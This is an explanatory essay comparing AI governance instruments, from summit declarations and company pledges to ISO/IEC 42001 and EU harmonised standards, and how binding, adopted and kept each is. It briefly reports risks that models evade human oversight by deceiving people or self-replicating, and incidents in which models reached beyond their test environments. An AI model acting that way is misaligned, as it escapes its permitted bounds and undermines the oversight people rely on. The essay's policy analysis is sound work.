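# AI governance by pledge, declaration, company policy and formal standard: how binding each is, who adopts it, and whether companies keep their word

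## The instruments and the four questions to ask of each

AI governance is the rules, promises and institutions through which governments, companies and other organisations try to steer how people build and use artificial intelligence. A few of the rules are statutes that a regulator or court can enforce. Many more are voluntary, including principles governments announce at summits, promises companies make at the White House, policies companies write for themselves, and technical standards they can adopt or ignore. People in the field still disagree about whether the voluntary measures work, and the debate is hard to follow without defined terms, because "work" can mean that companies signed, that they did what they signed, or that signing changed what they did.

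### Soft law and hard law

Lawyers call the voluntary instruments soft law. *“Soft Law” Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Marchant, 2019) defines soft law as instruments that set substantive expectations but that government cannot directly enforce. Soft law includes professional guidelines, private standards, codes of conduct and certification programmes. Hard law consists of statutes, regulations and treaties whose duties a court or regulator can enforce.

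The word "directly" matters because voluntary texts can still be enforced indirectly. Marchant points out that an insurer can refuse cover to a firm that has no risk-management programme, a funder can attach a code of conduct to a grant, and a government agency can pursue a firm for unfair or deceptive business practices. In the last case the state is enforcing the law against deception, and the voluntary text serves only as evidence of what the firm told the public.

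Marchant expected soft law to dominate because of the "pacing problem": AI develops faster than legislatures and agencies can write rules, and its risks fall under many agencies at once. In January 2019 he thought it safe to say that, barring a disaster, no comprehensive regulation would come for some time. That held in Europe for about five years, until the European Union adopted its AI Act in 2024. Pasqua's *Bridging Soft and Hard Law in AI Governance* calls the Act the first comprehensive legal framework on AI. In the United States the prediction still held in late 2026, when the law firm Baker Botts's *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) reported that the administration had repeatedly rejected calls for sweeping federal legislation.

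Other scholars draw the line between hard and soft law differently from Marchant. Shaffer and Pollack (2010), in *Hard vs. Soft Law*, sort scholars of international law into camps. Legal positivists hold that a rule either binds or does not, and they tend to reject the phrase "soft law" because they define law as binding. Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal treat hardness as a matter of degree. For them, hard law is binding and precise and gives a third party authority to interpret it, and law becomes soft when any of these features weakens. A positivist would call the 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer hard law because it is a treaty, but Abbott and Snidal's criteria make it soft because most of its commitments are so general. Shaffer and Pollack think the positivist view is right for a judge, who has to decide whether a text binds in a dispute, and the matter-of-degree view is right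 for negotiators, who can choose how binding to make the text beforehand.

Surveys of AI soft law can report very different totals because they define soft law differently. Rochel (2022), in *Learning from the Ethics of AI*, examined 41 sets of AI ethics guidelines and concluded that which of them count as soft law depends on one's view of international law. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) sorts instruments by formal legal status. It excludes voluntary codes that no governing body has issued, unless following the code creates a formal presumption that a firm complies with a law already in force.

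### Six kinds of instrument and who writes them

A declaration is a statement of shared aims that governments sign and that creates no legal duty. For example, the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (November 2026), available on Government.nl, opens by affirming a common responsibility for building AI that is safe and widely available.

A pledge is a public promise by companies to take stated actions, usually made to or with a government. For example, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026.

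A company safety framework, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, is a company's published policy on how it will test its most capable models for severe risks and what it will do if it finds them.

A code of practice is a detailed text that many parties draft under a law and that companies may follow to show they meet that law. The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, for example, covers part of the AI Act.

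A formal standard is a specification that a recognised standards body adopts under set procedures. Pasqua's example is ISO/IEC 42001, the first international standard for AI management systems, which the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) issued in 2023.

The last kind is the statute, such as California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act of 2025, better known by its bill number, SB 53.

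Governments often write declarations and companies often write pledges, but companies can endorse declarations too. Global News, in *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?*, lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Cohere among the first endorsers of the Paris text, along with Japan, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain. A third party can also draft a pledge. LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, reports that several AI developers signed ten "Dumfries House Principles" in late 2026. The Ditchley Foundation, a non-profit that runs conferences on relations between Britain and the United States, drafted them after King Charles III invited the parties to a meeting in Scotland.

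AI companies write their own safety frameworks. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) objects that AI laboratories design their own commitments, define the risks, choose the criteria, judge whether they have met them and revise the text alone. The paper also applies this objection to the White House and Seoul summit pledges, where it fits less well because a government at least took part in the negotiations.

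Treaties are the other extreme. Johnson and Bowman (2021), in *A Survey of Instruments and Institutions*, note that a treaty binds only the states that join it, so the firms that build AI are not parties to it or directly answerable under it. Intergovernmental bodies such as the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) consist mostly of richer countries, and the same few powerful states belong to several of them. Poorer regions have since written their own texts. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) lists two non-binding ones from 2024, a continental strategy from the African Union and a guide from the Association of Southeast Asian Nations.

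Documents in this field are often labelled "multistakeholder", meaning that governments, companies and civil society (charities, campaign groups, academics) all took part. Brookings' *How soft law is used in AI governance* attributes 21% of the AI soft-law programmes in its database to alliances of all three sectors and 36% to the public sector alone. But taking part can amount to very little. Johnson and Bowman describe a World Economic Forum AI council that had members from government, industry, non-governmental organisations and academia, but whose co-chairs were the president of Microsoft and the head of the firm Sinovation Ventures. They also present the body that harmonises drug-testing rules as a model. Regulators from Japan, the United States and Europe founded it in 1990 with the pharmaceutical industry's associations. Johnson and Bowman don't mention patients' groups in their account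 of its founding.

Standards committees work by consensus and are open in principle. In 2021 the joint ISO/IEC subcommittee on AI had 33 member states. But some standards bodies charge for participation, and Johnson and Bowman warn that the fees can exclude those who cannot afford them. So calling a standard "multistakeholder" means only that several kinds of organisation had some chance to speak. To know more, an outsider has to find out who drafted the text and who voted on it, which is why Johnson and Bowman want standards bodies to publish how they decide.

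### Obligation, precision and delegation

Abbott, Keohane and colleagues (2000), in *The Concept of Legalization*, with Snidal among the five authors, give the sliding scale its full form. It has three dimensions:

- Obligation means that a rule legally binds an actor, so that its conduct is open to scrutiny under the law. At the bottom of the scale are texts whose authors expressly deny any intent to be bound.
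- Precision means that a rule states unambiguously what conduct it requires, permits or forbids. At the bottom, nobody could tell whether a given act complies.
- Delegation means that third parties have authority to interpret and apply the rules, to settle disputes and possibly to make further rules. Courts that issue binding decisions are at the top and pure political bargaining is at the bottom.

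The table places the six kinds of instrument on these dimensions. The row for technical standards follows Abbott and colleagues' classification. The other rows are rough judgements, based on applying their indicators to a typical instrument of each kind.

| Kind | Main author | Obligation | Precision | Delegation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declaration | Governments | None | Low | Low |
| Pledge | Companies, with a government or other convener | None | Low to medium | Low |
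| Safety framework | The company itself | None | Medium; varies by company | Low |
| Code of practice | Many parties, under a law | Optional, but the law behind it binds | Medium to high | Medium: a regulator applies the law behind it |
| Formal standard | A standards body | Low | High | Low |
| Statute | A legislature | High | Varies | High |

The row for pledges also fits the White House accord, even though the accord provides for outside auditors. According to Baker Botts, a committee of the company's own board acts on the auditors' reports, and the accord has no formal enforcement mechanism. President Trump called it "morally binding", but Abbott and colleagues treat a moral duty as different in kind from a legal one, so the phrase adds nothing under obligation. The accord has since become somewhat more precise. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*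 gives the dates that the White House announced in December 2026. The commitment is hedged, since each company "will aim to" have an independent board committee review its compliance by 31 January 2027.

The dimensions vary independently in other instruments too. A technical standard can specify a test procedure in exact detail without obliging any firm to run the test. The Sherman Act, the American antitrust statute, is hard law, but its wording is about as loose as a summit declaration's. It prohibits conspiracies "in restraint of trade" and leaves the courts to work out what that covers. A century of precedent has made the law far more exact than its text. The 1963 treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere is binding and quite precise, but it delegates almost no authority.

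The effect of a vague text, then, depends on who interprets it. Abbott and colleagues observe that where courts and agencies are weak, the actors an imprecise norm is meant to govern usually interpret it themselves. A judge will eventually decide what "appropriate safeguards" means in a statute, but a company decides what the phrase means in its own policy.

Shaffer and Pollack cite Martha Finnemore and Stephen Toope, who object that a formal definition of this sort hides how law operates in practice. Shaffer and Pollack accept much of this, agreeing that states can ignore binding rulings and that a soft text may change conduct more than a hard one. They keep the scheme because it describes the choices open to drafters without prejudging the results. Abbott and colleagues deliberately left obedience out of their definition of law, because including it would have made the definition useless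 for testing whether legal form makes people obey.

### Enforceability, uptake, compliance and effect

Four questions apply to each of the six kinds of instrument. Enforceability is whether someone has the power to detect a breach and impose a consequence. This is close to obligation and delegation combined, but it also includes detection, because a binding rule is not enforceable in practice if nobody can check whether it is followed. Uptake is how many of the parties an instrument is meant for have signed it, adopted it or been certified to it. Compliance is whether a signatory does what the instrument requires. Effect is how a signatory's behavior differs from what it would have been without the instrument.

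An example with invented numbers shows how much the answers can differ. A government asks AI developers to pledge to publish a safety plan and follow it. Sixteen firms sign, twelve publish a plan, and eight of those follow it. Six of the eight would have done the same without the pledge.

Uptake is 80% if the government was aiming at 20 firms and 10% if it was aiming at 160, since sixteen signed. Compliance is 75% (12 of 16) if we check only whether the plan exists, and 50% (8 of 16) if we check conduct as well. The pledge changed conduct at two firms, or one signatory in eight. These figures don't measure enforceability, which depends on whether anyone could have inspected the eight firms that fell short and penalized them.

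Even the count of two firms is a simplification, because it includes only firms that kept the whole promise. Shaffer and Pollack quote the legal scholar Kal Raustiala, who distinguishes compliance from effectiveness. Compliance means only that behaviour matches the rule, while an effective rule has caused a change in behaviour, whether or not that change reaches the level the rule requires. Some of the four firms that published a plan and then neglected it might never have published anything without the pledge, in which case the pledge would have had an effect without full compliance.

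A rule can also be fully obeyed without changing behavior. Abbott and colleagues imagine drivers who normally travel at 50 miles per hour. They would all comply with a speed limit of 55 without slowing down, while a sign reading "drive slowly" might bring them down to 40.

Each question needs its own kind of evidence. Readers can judge enforceability largely from an instrument's text and the powers of whoever backs it, but the text does not show whether anybody complies. Abbott and colleagues list reciprocity and reputation among the reasons for compliance that are unrelated to legal status.

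The number of signatures measures uptake, but it is misleading when the most relevant parties haven't signed. The Antalya AI Pledge, on the environmental costs of AI, had 90 endorsements at its launch in November 2026. *COP31 AI pledge draws little support from US tech giants* (2026) reports that only nine came from countries and that Alibaba was the only large technology company to endorse it. Uptake was close to nil among the firms that run the biggest data centres.

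Researchers measure compliance by comparing what a company does with what it promised. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scored the 16 companies that signed the 2023 White House commitments on 30 indicators each, using public information up to the end of 2024. A low score may mean that a company broke its promise, or that it kept it without disclosing that publicly. A company with a high score might have behaved the same way without signing.

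Effect is the hardest of the four to establish, because nobody can observe what firms would have done without the pledge. Marchant complains that the "good guys" comply with soft law and the "bad guys" do not. If careful firms are also more likely to sign, then in a simple comparison of firms that signed with firms that did not, a difference that existed before the pledge will look like its effect.

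## What the declarations and pledges say

A reader can judge how enforceable a voluntary text is by five things: the main verb, the act the signatory promises, the deadline, who checks compliance, and what happens to a signatory that fails. The main AI declarations and pledges that governments and companies have made since 2023 all have a main verb, and most name a promised act, but few set deadlines and none include penalties.

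### Summit declarations

Britain hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The governments that attended, including those of the United States and China, agreed on *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023). They affirm, recognise, welcome, note and encourage many things in it, but their strongest verb is "resolve", which they use only for cooperation. They resolve to work together, to support an international research network on the safety of frontier AI (roughly, general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones of the day), and to sustain a global dialogue. It would be hard to show that a government had broken any of these resolutions, because almost any meeting or research grant would count as keeping them. The only date the governments set is 2024, when they hope to meet again.

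The governments wrote that developers of frontier AI have a particularly strong responsibility for its safety, and they "encourage" developers to be open about how they plan to measure and reduce harmful capabilities. No company signed the declaration, so a company that ignored this encouragement would not be breaking a promise it had made.

The governments come closest to promising action where they resolve to cooperate on frontier risks in order to "identify, understand and as appropriate act". Each government decides for itself when action is appropriate, so one that studied the risks for years and passed no law could still claim to have kept its word. The drafters used "as appropriate" or "where appropriate" repeatedly, perhaps because they needed a text that both the United States and China could accept.

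The second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, produced a leaders' declaration, an annexed statement on safety science and a longer statement by ministers. The Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) contains all three. The ministers were more specific about the dangers than the governments at Bletchley, naming two severe risks: that a model could meaningfully help non-state groups to obtain or use chemical or biological weapons, and that it could evade human oversight, for instance by deceiving people or replicating itself without permission.

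The ministers made only loose promises about these risks. They "plan to" work with companies, academics and civil society to identify the thresholds at which the risks become severe, "with the ambition of developing proposals for consideration" before the next summit, in France. They set no firmer deadline. The UK government's press release on the outcome is titled *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, but in the text officials also wrote of an "ambition". On the scale of Abbott and colleagues, the Seoul texts are more precise than the Bletchley one but no more binding.

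Summits in Paris in February 2025 and New Delhi in February 2026 also produced declarations. The February 2025 declaration is a different text from the Paris Declaration on AI safety and security, which dates from November 2026.

In Seoul the leaders also wrote that they "continue to focus on supporting the operationalisation" of the Hiroshima code of conduct. The G7, a group of seven rich democracies, drew up the code in 2023 under Japan's leadership to guide organisations that develop advanced AI. Under an OECD reporting framework, developers describe how they apply the code, and the OECD publishes their answers. Outsiders can therefore compare companies' answers to the same questions, but the answers are self-reported.

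### The White House commitments of 2023

In July 2023 seven companies, including Google, Microsoft, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic, made eight promises at the White House. The official fact sheet, which AGORA's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) reproduces in an online collection of AI policy documents, has them in short form. The companies commit to:

- test their AI systems before release, partly through independent experts;
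- share information about managing AI risks with other companies, governments, civil society and academics;
- protect unreleased model weights (the numbers that a model learns in training, and the most valuable thing to steal) against hackers and insiders;
- make it easier for outsiders to find and report vulnerabilities;
- develop technical means, such as watermarks, of showing users that AI made something;
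- report publicly on their systems' capabilities, limitations and appropriate uses;
- prioritise research on risks to society, such as bias and loss of privacy;
- develop AI that helps with large problems such as cancer and climate change.

An outsider could check some of these promises, such as whether a company offers bug bounties, which are rewards for people who report flaws. According to JD Supra's *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies*, the full document includes these bounties and a rule that only staff whose job requires it may have access to the weights. The last two promises are much harder to break. Any firm with a medical research project has arguably kept the eighth, and nobody can tell whether a company "prioritises" a kind of research without knowing what else it spends money on.

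The fact sheet also gives the impression that the companies promised to test all "their AI systems". But in the full text, the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), commitments that mention particular models apply only to generative models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". Those commitments therefore covered no model that any of the companies had released when they signed. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023) lists the excluded models as GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2, Titan and, for images, DALL-E 2.

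The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) records that eight more companies joined in September. The scope also changed. The later text, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), sets the threshold for testing at the signing company's own most advanced model rather than at the industry frontier. Suppose a firm's best model is far weaker than GPT-4, and the firm trains a new one that is better but still weaker than GPT-4. The firm could release the new model without testing it under the July wording, but has to test it under the September wording. The change matters most for firms behind the leaders, since a firm that never reached the industry frontier could have signed the July text and never had to test a model. For the leading firm, the two wordings have nearly the same effect.

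Unlike the July preamble, the September text also recognises that companies have different responsibilities depending on their role, and that how they manage risk under each commitment "is specific to the capabilities of each AI system". The September text therefore covers a wider range of models but gives companies more room to decide what each model needs.

Neither text has a deadline. The companies "intend" their commitments to last until regulations on substantially the same issues come into force, but the drafters didn't specify whose regulations count. The US had no sweeping federal AI law by late 2026, so on one reading the commitments still applied. But a company could argue that the EU's AI Act or California's SB 53 had already replaced them, at least in part.

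Davis Wright Tremaine found no enforcement or compliance mechanism in the announcement. The closest thing to monitoring is the administration's promise in the fact sheet to "continue to remind these companies of their responsibilities". James Steyer, head of the nonprofit Common Sense Media, told O'Brien and Miller in their report on the July announcement that many tech companies had historically failed to "walk the walk" on voluntary pledges.

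### The Seoul commitments and the parts of a safety framework

Companies made a more demanding set of promises, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, at the Seoul summit in May 2024. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) contains the full text. The companies repeated the eight White House promises almost item by item, now describing them as "current best practices". Each company also promised to publish a safety framework focused on severe risks by the time of the summit in France.

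Seoul gave these frameworks a common outline, which has four main parts:

- Risk identification. The company assesses what could go wrong with a model over its whole life. It looks at the model's capabilities, the setting in which people will use it, and how well the safeguards work.
- Thresholds. The company sets out the point at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless something reduced it. It explains how it chose that point and gives examples, and it should be possible to assess whether a model has crossed the line.
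- Mitigations. The company describes how it will keep risks below the thresholds, for example by changing how the model behaves or by guarding the weights more closely.
- Governance. The company assigns responsibility and resources for all this, sets out what it will do when a model reaches a threshold, and reports publicly on how it is carrying out the commitments.

Under the outline, the companies also "commit not to develop or deploy a model or system at all", "in the extreme", if mitigations cannot keep its risks below the thresholds. None of the eight White House commitments includes such a promise. Taken at face value, it would require a company to give up a product, possibly after spending a great deal to train it.

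The company sets the risk thresholds and judges whether the remaining risk is below them, so it decides how much the promise restricts it. It is supposed to take advice on the thresholds from "trusted actors", including its home government "as appropriate", but it makes the final choice. A cautious company could choose a low threshold and stop early, while a reckless one could keep the promise without ever holding anything back by choosing a threshold that no model is likely to reach. The UK government left this out of its press release, which summarised the commitment as a promise not to develop or deploy models "if the risks cannot be sufficiently mitigated". A reader could easily suppose that someone other than the company decides what is sufficient.

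Companies can also change where they draw the line later, because they wrote into the commitments that their approaches "may evolve in the future", provided they explain the changes publicly. Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, gives the best defence of this flexibility. He discusses "if-then commitments", in which a company promises certain safeguards if a model turns out to have a certain capability. He accepts that these are often vague, that companies don't justify them at length, and that companies themselves call them preliminary. But he thinks rigorous research on AI risk could easily take decades, and that a company will learn faster by publishing a rough policy, finding the faults and revising it, much as it does with its products. He would rather critics asked how often companies revise their frameworks and whether they resolve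 the open questions.

That is a reasonable case for letting companies rewrite their testing methods, but a weaker one for letting them rewrite the threshold at which they have promised to stop. A company is most likely to want a higher threshold when one of its models is about to cross the existing one, which is also when the promise is supposed to restrain it. The duty to publish reasons makes it harder to raise the threshold quietly, but a company can still do so openly.

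The phrase "as appropriate" weakens the Seoul text in the same way as the Bletchley one. The companies promise to assess risks "before deploying that model or system, and, as appropriate, before and during training". An outsider could in principle catch a company breaking the deployment commitment, by showing that it released a model without assessing it first. To prove a breach of the training commitment, the outsider would also have to show that an assessment was appropriate at that stage, which the company could deny.

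The commitments also provide for little monitoring. The companies promise public transparency, except where it would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information "to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit". They should share what they cannot publish with trusted actors such as their home governments, again "as appropriate". They also promise to explain "how, if at all," outsiders help assess their risks and their adherence to their own frameworks, so a company could keep this promise by disclosing that it involves no outsiders.

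### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. All of the companies except Nvidia had been in the original group that signed at Seoul. The accord's name is misleading, because it is about the frontier models that companies are training and selling now, while researchers usually use "superintelligence" to mean a future system far more capable than people. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that Trump ordered federal agencies on the same day to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence".

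The text takes up a single page, with the signatures on another. The conservative outlet The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes most of it. Each company agrees to four layers of control:

1. It will "implement robust internal controls" to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment (whether they behave as people intend) during training and deployment. The controls cover areas like cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and they must ensure that models do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways.
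2. It will "empower an internal team" to ensure that the controls are working and that someone fixes any problems.
3. It will work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", who assesses whether the controls are operating as intended.
4. It will "designate an independent committee of the board of directors" to oversee the work, receive reports from the internal teams and the outside auditors, and ensure that the company fixes what they find.

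The companies also agree to meet to establish standards and best practices. They say that over time "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", and that they are committed to the steps whether or not anyone requires them.

These commitments are firmer than Seoul's in two respects. First, the companies promise to monitor models during training without adding "as appropriate". Monitoring was topical because, as Mascellino notes, three of the signatories had recently disclosed incidents in which models reached beyond their test environments. Second, the companies promise an outside assessment, whereas at Seoul they only had to explain whether outsiders were involved.

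The accord is weaker in other respects, with no thresholds and no promise to withhold a model. When a control fails or an auditor finds a fault, the company must fix the problem, but the National Law Review, a legal publication, points out that the board committee has no instructions for handling a serious fault. Companies also don't have to publish the audit reports, so, as the National Law Review observes, the public may have to take a company's word that it passed.

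Most of the criticism has been about the auditors. Kumari's *US AI accord* reports that the companies did not agree on a common auditor or a single method of testing. The National Law Review adds that they set no qualifications for auditors and no test of independence. A company can choose and pay its own auditor, and agree with it on what to examine.

Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, a commentary in *Fortune*, argues that two developers could both honour the accord through assessments of very different quality, and customers could not tell them apart. An evaluator might agree to a narrow scope that leaves out the main risks, then issue a favourable report. It might also have helped design the controls it examines. Desai wants minimum qualifications for assessors, published methods, disclosure of conflicts of interest and independent review of the assessors' own work. She has a commercial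 interest in these proposals because she runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance of the kind she recommends. The gap is still real, and the National Law Review independently found most of it.

Rules on auditor independence would be fairly easy to borrow from financial auditing, but a reliable method of testing may not exist yet, so even an entirely independent auditor could certify controls that fail in use. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that the AI companies and outside evaluators interviewed agreed that the science is far from able to guarantee that AI systems behave as people intend. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the loss of human control over AI, said it is very hard to make test results informative outside the specific settings of the test. Anka Reuel, who studies evaluation at Stanford, said results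 get less accurate as evaluators move from single models to systems of several interacting agents.

The National Law Review gives some weight to a defence of the accord's vagueness. If a government prescribed every technical safeguard, its rules might soon be obsolete, whereas a general duty to have effective controls and independent testing could last. That argument supports leaving the technical details open, but it doesn't explain why the companies didn't say who counts as independent, a question that hardly changes from one model to the next. If the signatories settle that question at their own meetings, the companies being audited will also be writing the standards for the audits.

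The companies made the accord more specific on 3 December 2026, when they met members of the administration's AI task force. According to the White House statement quoted by CNA, they agreed that by 31 December 2026 they would form an internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for implementing internal controls. They also "committed to having in place minimum internal standards for internal controls" by 31 January 2027.

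These are the first dates attached to the accord, and they make some failures visible, such as a company having no auditor on 1 January. The order is odd, because the auditor is due a month before the company needs even minimum standards for the controls the auditor is supposed to assess. The wording also differs. The accord provides for an "independent" auditor or evaluator to assess the controls, while the December statement refers to an "external auditor to monitor model safety". That may just be loose drafting, but a firm can be external to a company without being independent of it, for example if it earns most of its income from that company.

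The weakest wording is still "will aim to", which applies to the board committee's review of compliance, due by the same January date. Until somebody else takes on that job, a company's own board committee is the formal judge of whether the company has kept its word. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the day's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* reported that Trump was considering a ten-member government committee to oversee AI safety, but he named no members and did not specify how it would work.

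### The texts side by side

| Text | Main verb | Specific act | Deadline | Who checks | Consequence of breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration (2023) | "Resolve" | Cooperate to identify and understand frontier risks, and act "as appropriate" | None | Nobody named | None |
| Seoul Declaration and Ministerial Statement (2024) | "Affirm", "plan to" | Develop proposals on risk thresholds | An "ambition" to do so before the summit in France | Nobody named | None |
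| White House commitments (2023) | "Commit to" | Test new models before release, protect weights, report capabilities, and five others | None; they run until similar regulation is in force | Nobody named; the administration offers reminders | None stated |
| Frontier AI Safety Commitments, Seoul (2024) | "Undertake to", "commit not to" | Publish a safety framework; do not develop or deploy a model whose risks stay above the company's threshold | The summit in France, for the framework only | The company, which explains what part outsiders play, "if at all" | None stated |
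| White House Accord (2026), with the December milestones | "Implement", "empower", "designate"; "will aim to" for the board committee's review | Set up internal controls, an internal team, an outside audit and a board committee | 31 December 2026 and 31 January 2027 | An auditor the company hires and a committee of its own board | None stated |

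## Formal standards and the ways a voluntary text becomes binding

The companies that signed the White House accord agreed to outside audits but did not agree on the criteria auditors should use. Standards bodies write such criteria. A company can ignore a formal standard, just as it can refuse a pledge, but it cannot revise the standard alone. For some standards, an accredited third party checks whether the company complies. Legislators, buyers and courts can attach legal consequences to a formal standard, a pledge or a company's own policy.

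### How a standards body makes a standard

A member of ISO or the IEC, usually a national standards body, proposes a new standard, and the relevant committee votes on whether to develop it. A working group of experts writes a draft and the committee comments on it until most objections are resolved. The national bodies then vote on the draft. If enough of them approve, the working group deals with their comments, the national bodies sometimes vote again on the final text, and ISO publishes it. The whole process usually takes about three years.

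Europe's standards bodies work in much the same way. The European Committee for Standardization (CEN) and its electrotechnical counterpart, CENELEC, share an AI committee, Joint Technical Committee 21 (JTC 21). The European Commission asked the two bodies for AI standards on 22 May 2023, according to the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*. The first standard written for the AI Act, on quality management, reached the Enquiry stage, when national members comment and vote, on 30 October 2025, according to iTeh Standards' catalogue entry *prEN 18286*. Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology rules, lists the standard as adopted on 12 July 2026 and applicable from 14 October 2026. The process took nearly three years and five months from the Commission's request to the date the standard became applicable, and national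 members had no draft to vote on for the first 29 months.

To speed up their work, CEN and CENELEC announced in *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) that a draft that did well at the Enquiry could skip the second vote, the Formal Vote. Comments from the Enquiry would then be held over for the next version of the standard. They called the measure exceptional and temporary. The quality-management standard may not have skipped the Formal Vote, because iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence* lists a formal approval vote for it that closed on 11 June 2026.

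### ISO/IEC 42001 and what a certificate proves

ISO/IEC 42001 is a management-system standard, so it covers how an organisation runs its AI work, not how any particular AI system performs. *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (Dhiman, 2026), a practitioner's comparison of the main instruments, describes the main requirements as a cycle in which the organisation plans, carries out the plan, checks the results and corrects what went wrong. The organisation must assess the risks of its AI and, where a system could seriously affect people or society, that impact as well.

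An annex lists 38 controls under nine objectives. Controls are specific safeguards, such as procedures for managing data. Other annexes explain how to apply the controls and list common sources of risk, such as model drift, where a model becomes less accurate as the world changes. ISO's older standards on quality and information security have the same structure, so a firm that already follows them can fit the new one into its existing routines.

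Certification is voluntary. A firm that wants a certificate hires a certification body, whose competence a separate accreditation body has checked. The certificate typically lasts three years, and auditors return each year for a shorter surveillance audit. Accreditation partly answers Desai's complaint about the White House accord, that nobody sets minimum qualifications for the assessors, but the firm still chooses and pays its own auditor.

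The certificate is good evidence that a firm looks for problems in an organised way, but much weaker evidence that it has found them. Suppose a firm sells software that ranks job applicants. It can get the certificate if its records show that it has an AI policy, has put someone in charge, has assessed how the software affects applicants and has followed up the problems it found. The auditor doesn't have to test whether the software ranks women below equally qualified men. If the firm's own test was too weak to reveal that bias, the firm could pass the audit while its software went on discriminating.

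Testing can reveal what paperwork misses, as a small study of a real system shows. In *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems*, Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald (2026) assessed software that reads emotions from faces, which an art installation had used to change the course of a film according to the viewer's expression. They used a catalogue from the German research organisation Fraunhofer. The catalogue is a long questionnaire about the technical properties of a single system.

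The original software was no longer in active development, so they rebuilt it. Their first assessment showed that the data contained too little information on race and age to tell whether the system worked equally well for everyone. Technical tests then exposed further faults, including inconsistent performance. The improved version was more accurate and met the catalogue's criteria for reliability and fairness, the two of its six dimensions that they examined. The assessment was not independent, since they built and repaired the system themselves, but their finding about testing doesn't depend on who assessed the system. They also warn that an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate does not automatically mean compliance with the AI Act.

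Standards that set a required result would avoid some of this. Schiff (2026), in *Strategies for Harmonizing Fragmented AI Ethics Frameworks, Standards, and Regulations*, contrasts process-based standards, which prescribe procedures, with outcome-based ones, which set targets. For the hiring software, an outcome standard might cap the difference between its shortlisting rates for men and women. Schiff thinks outcome standards leave firms free to find their own methods, but can be hard to audit, and firms may game the measure. Process standards are easier to verify, but also easier to turn into a box-ticking exercise. He notes that even the ISO/IEC documents on robustness and bias often don't set precise numerical thresholds.

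### The NIST framework

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a government agency, published its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. The framework covers many of the same topics as ISO/IEC 42001 but has no certification. Its four functions are Govern (set policies and responsibilities), Map (work out where and how people will use the system and what could go wrong), Measure (assess the risks) and Manage (deal with them). NIST also names seven characteristics of trustworthy AI, including safety, privacy and fairness. In July 2024 it added a profile for generative AI that lists twelve areas of risk and more than two hundred suggested actions.

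The framework's actions are only suggestions, so a firm can choose the ones that suit it and still say it follows the framework. No accredited body verifies the claim. This makes the framework easy to adopt, especially for a small firm that could not afford an audit, but it also means that outsiders learn little from hearing that a firm has adopted it. Dhiman nevertheless finds that American agencies increasingly expect it as a baseline when they buy AI.

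### Harmonised standards and the presumption of conformity

The EU's AI Act gives some standards a legal effect that ISO/IEC 42001 lacks. The Act sets requirements for high-risk AI systems, such as those that police forces, employers and lenders use to make decisions about people. Many of these requirements are very general. Article 15, for example, demands an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity without giving any figures. Harmonised standards are supposed to supply the detail, in four steps:

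1. The Commission asks CEN and CENELEC to write standards on the Act's requirements.
2. JTC 21 drafts them and the national members approve them.
3. The Commission checks each text against the Act. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, it submits the standard for reference in the EU's Official Journal if the text accurately reflects the law.
4. A system that meets the standard then has a presumption of conformity. Authorities must take it to satisfy the requirements that the standard covers, until someone shows otherwise.

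A firm can still ignore the standard, but it must then find its own way to show that its system is, for example, appropriately robust, with no agreed measure to point to. Most firms will find it cheaper and safer to follow the standard, which is why Schiff calls a standard de facto mandatory when a law refers to it.

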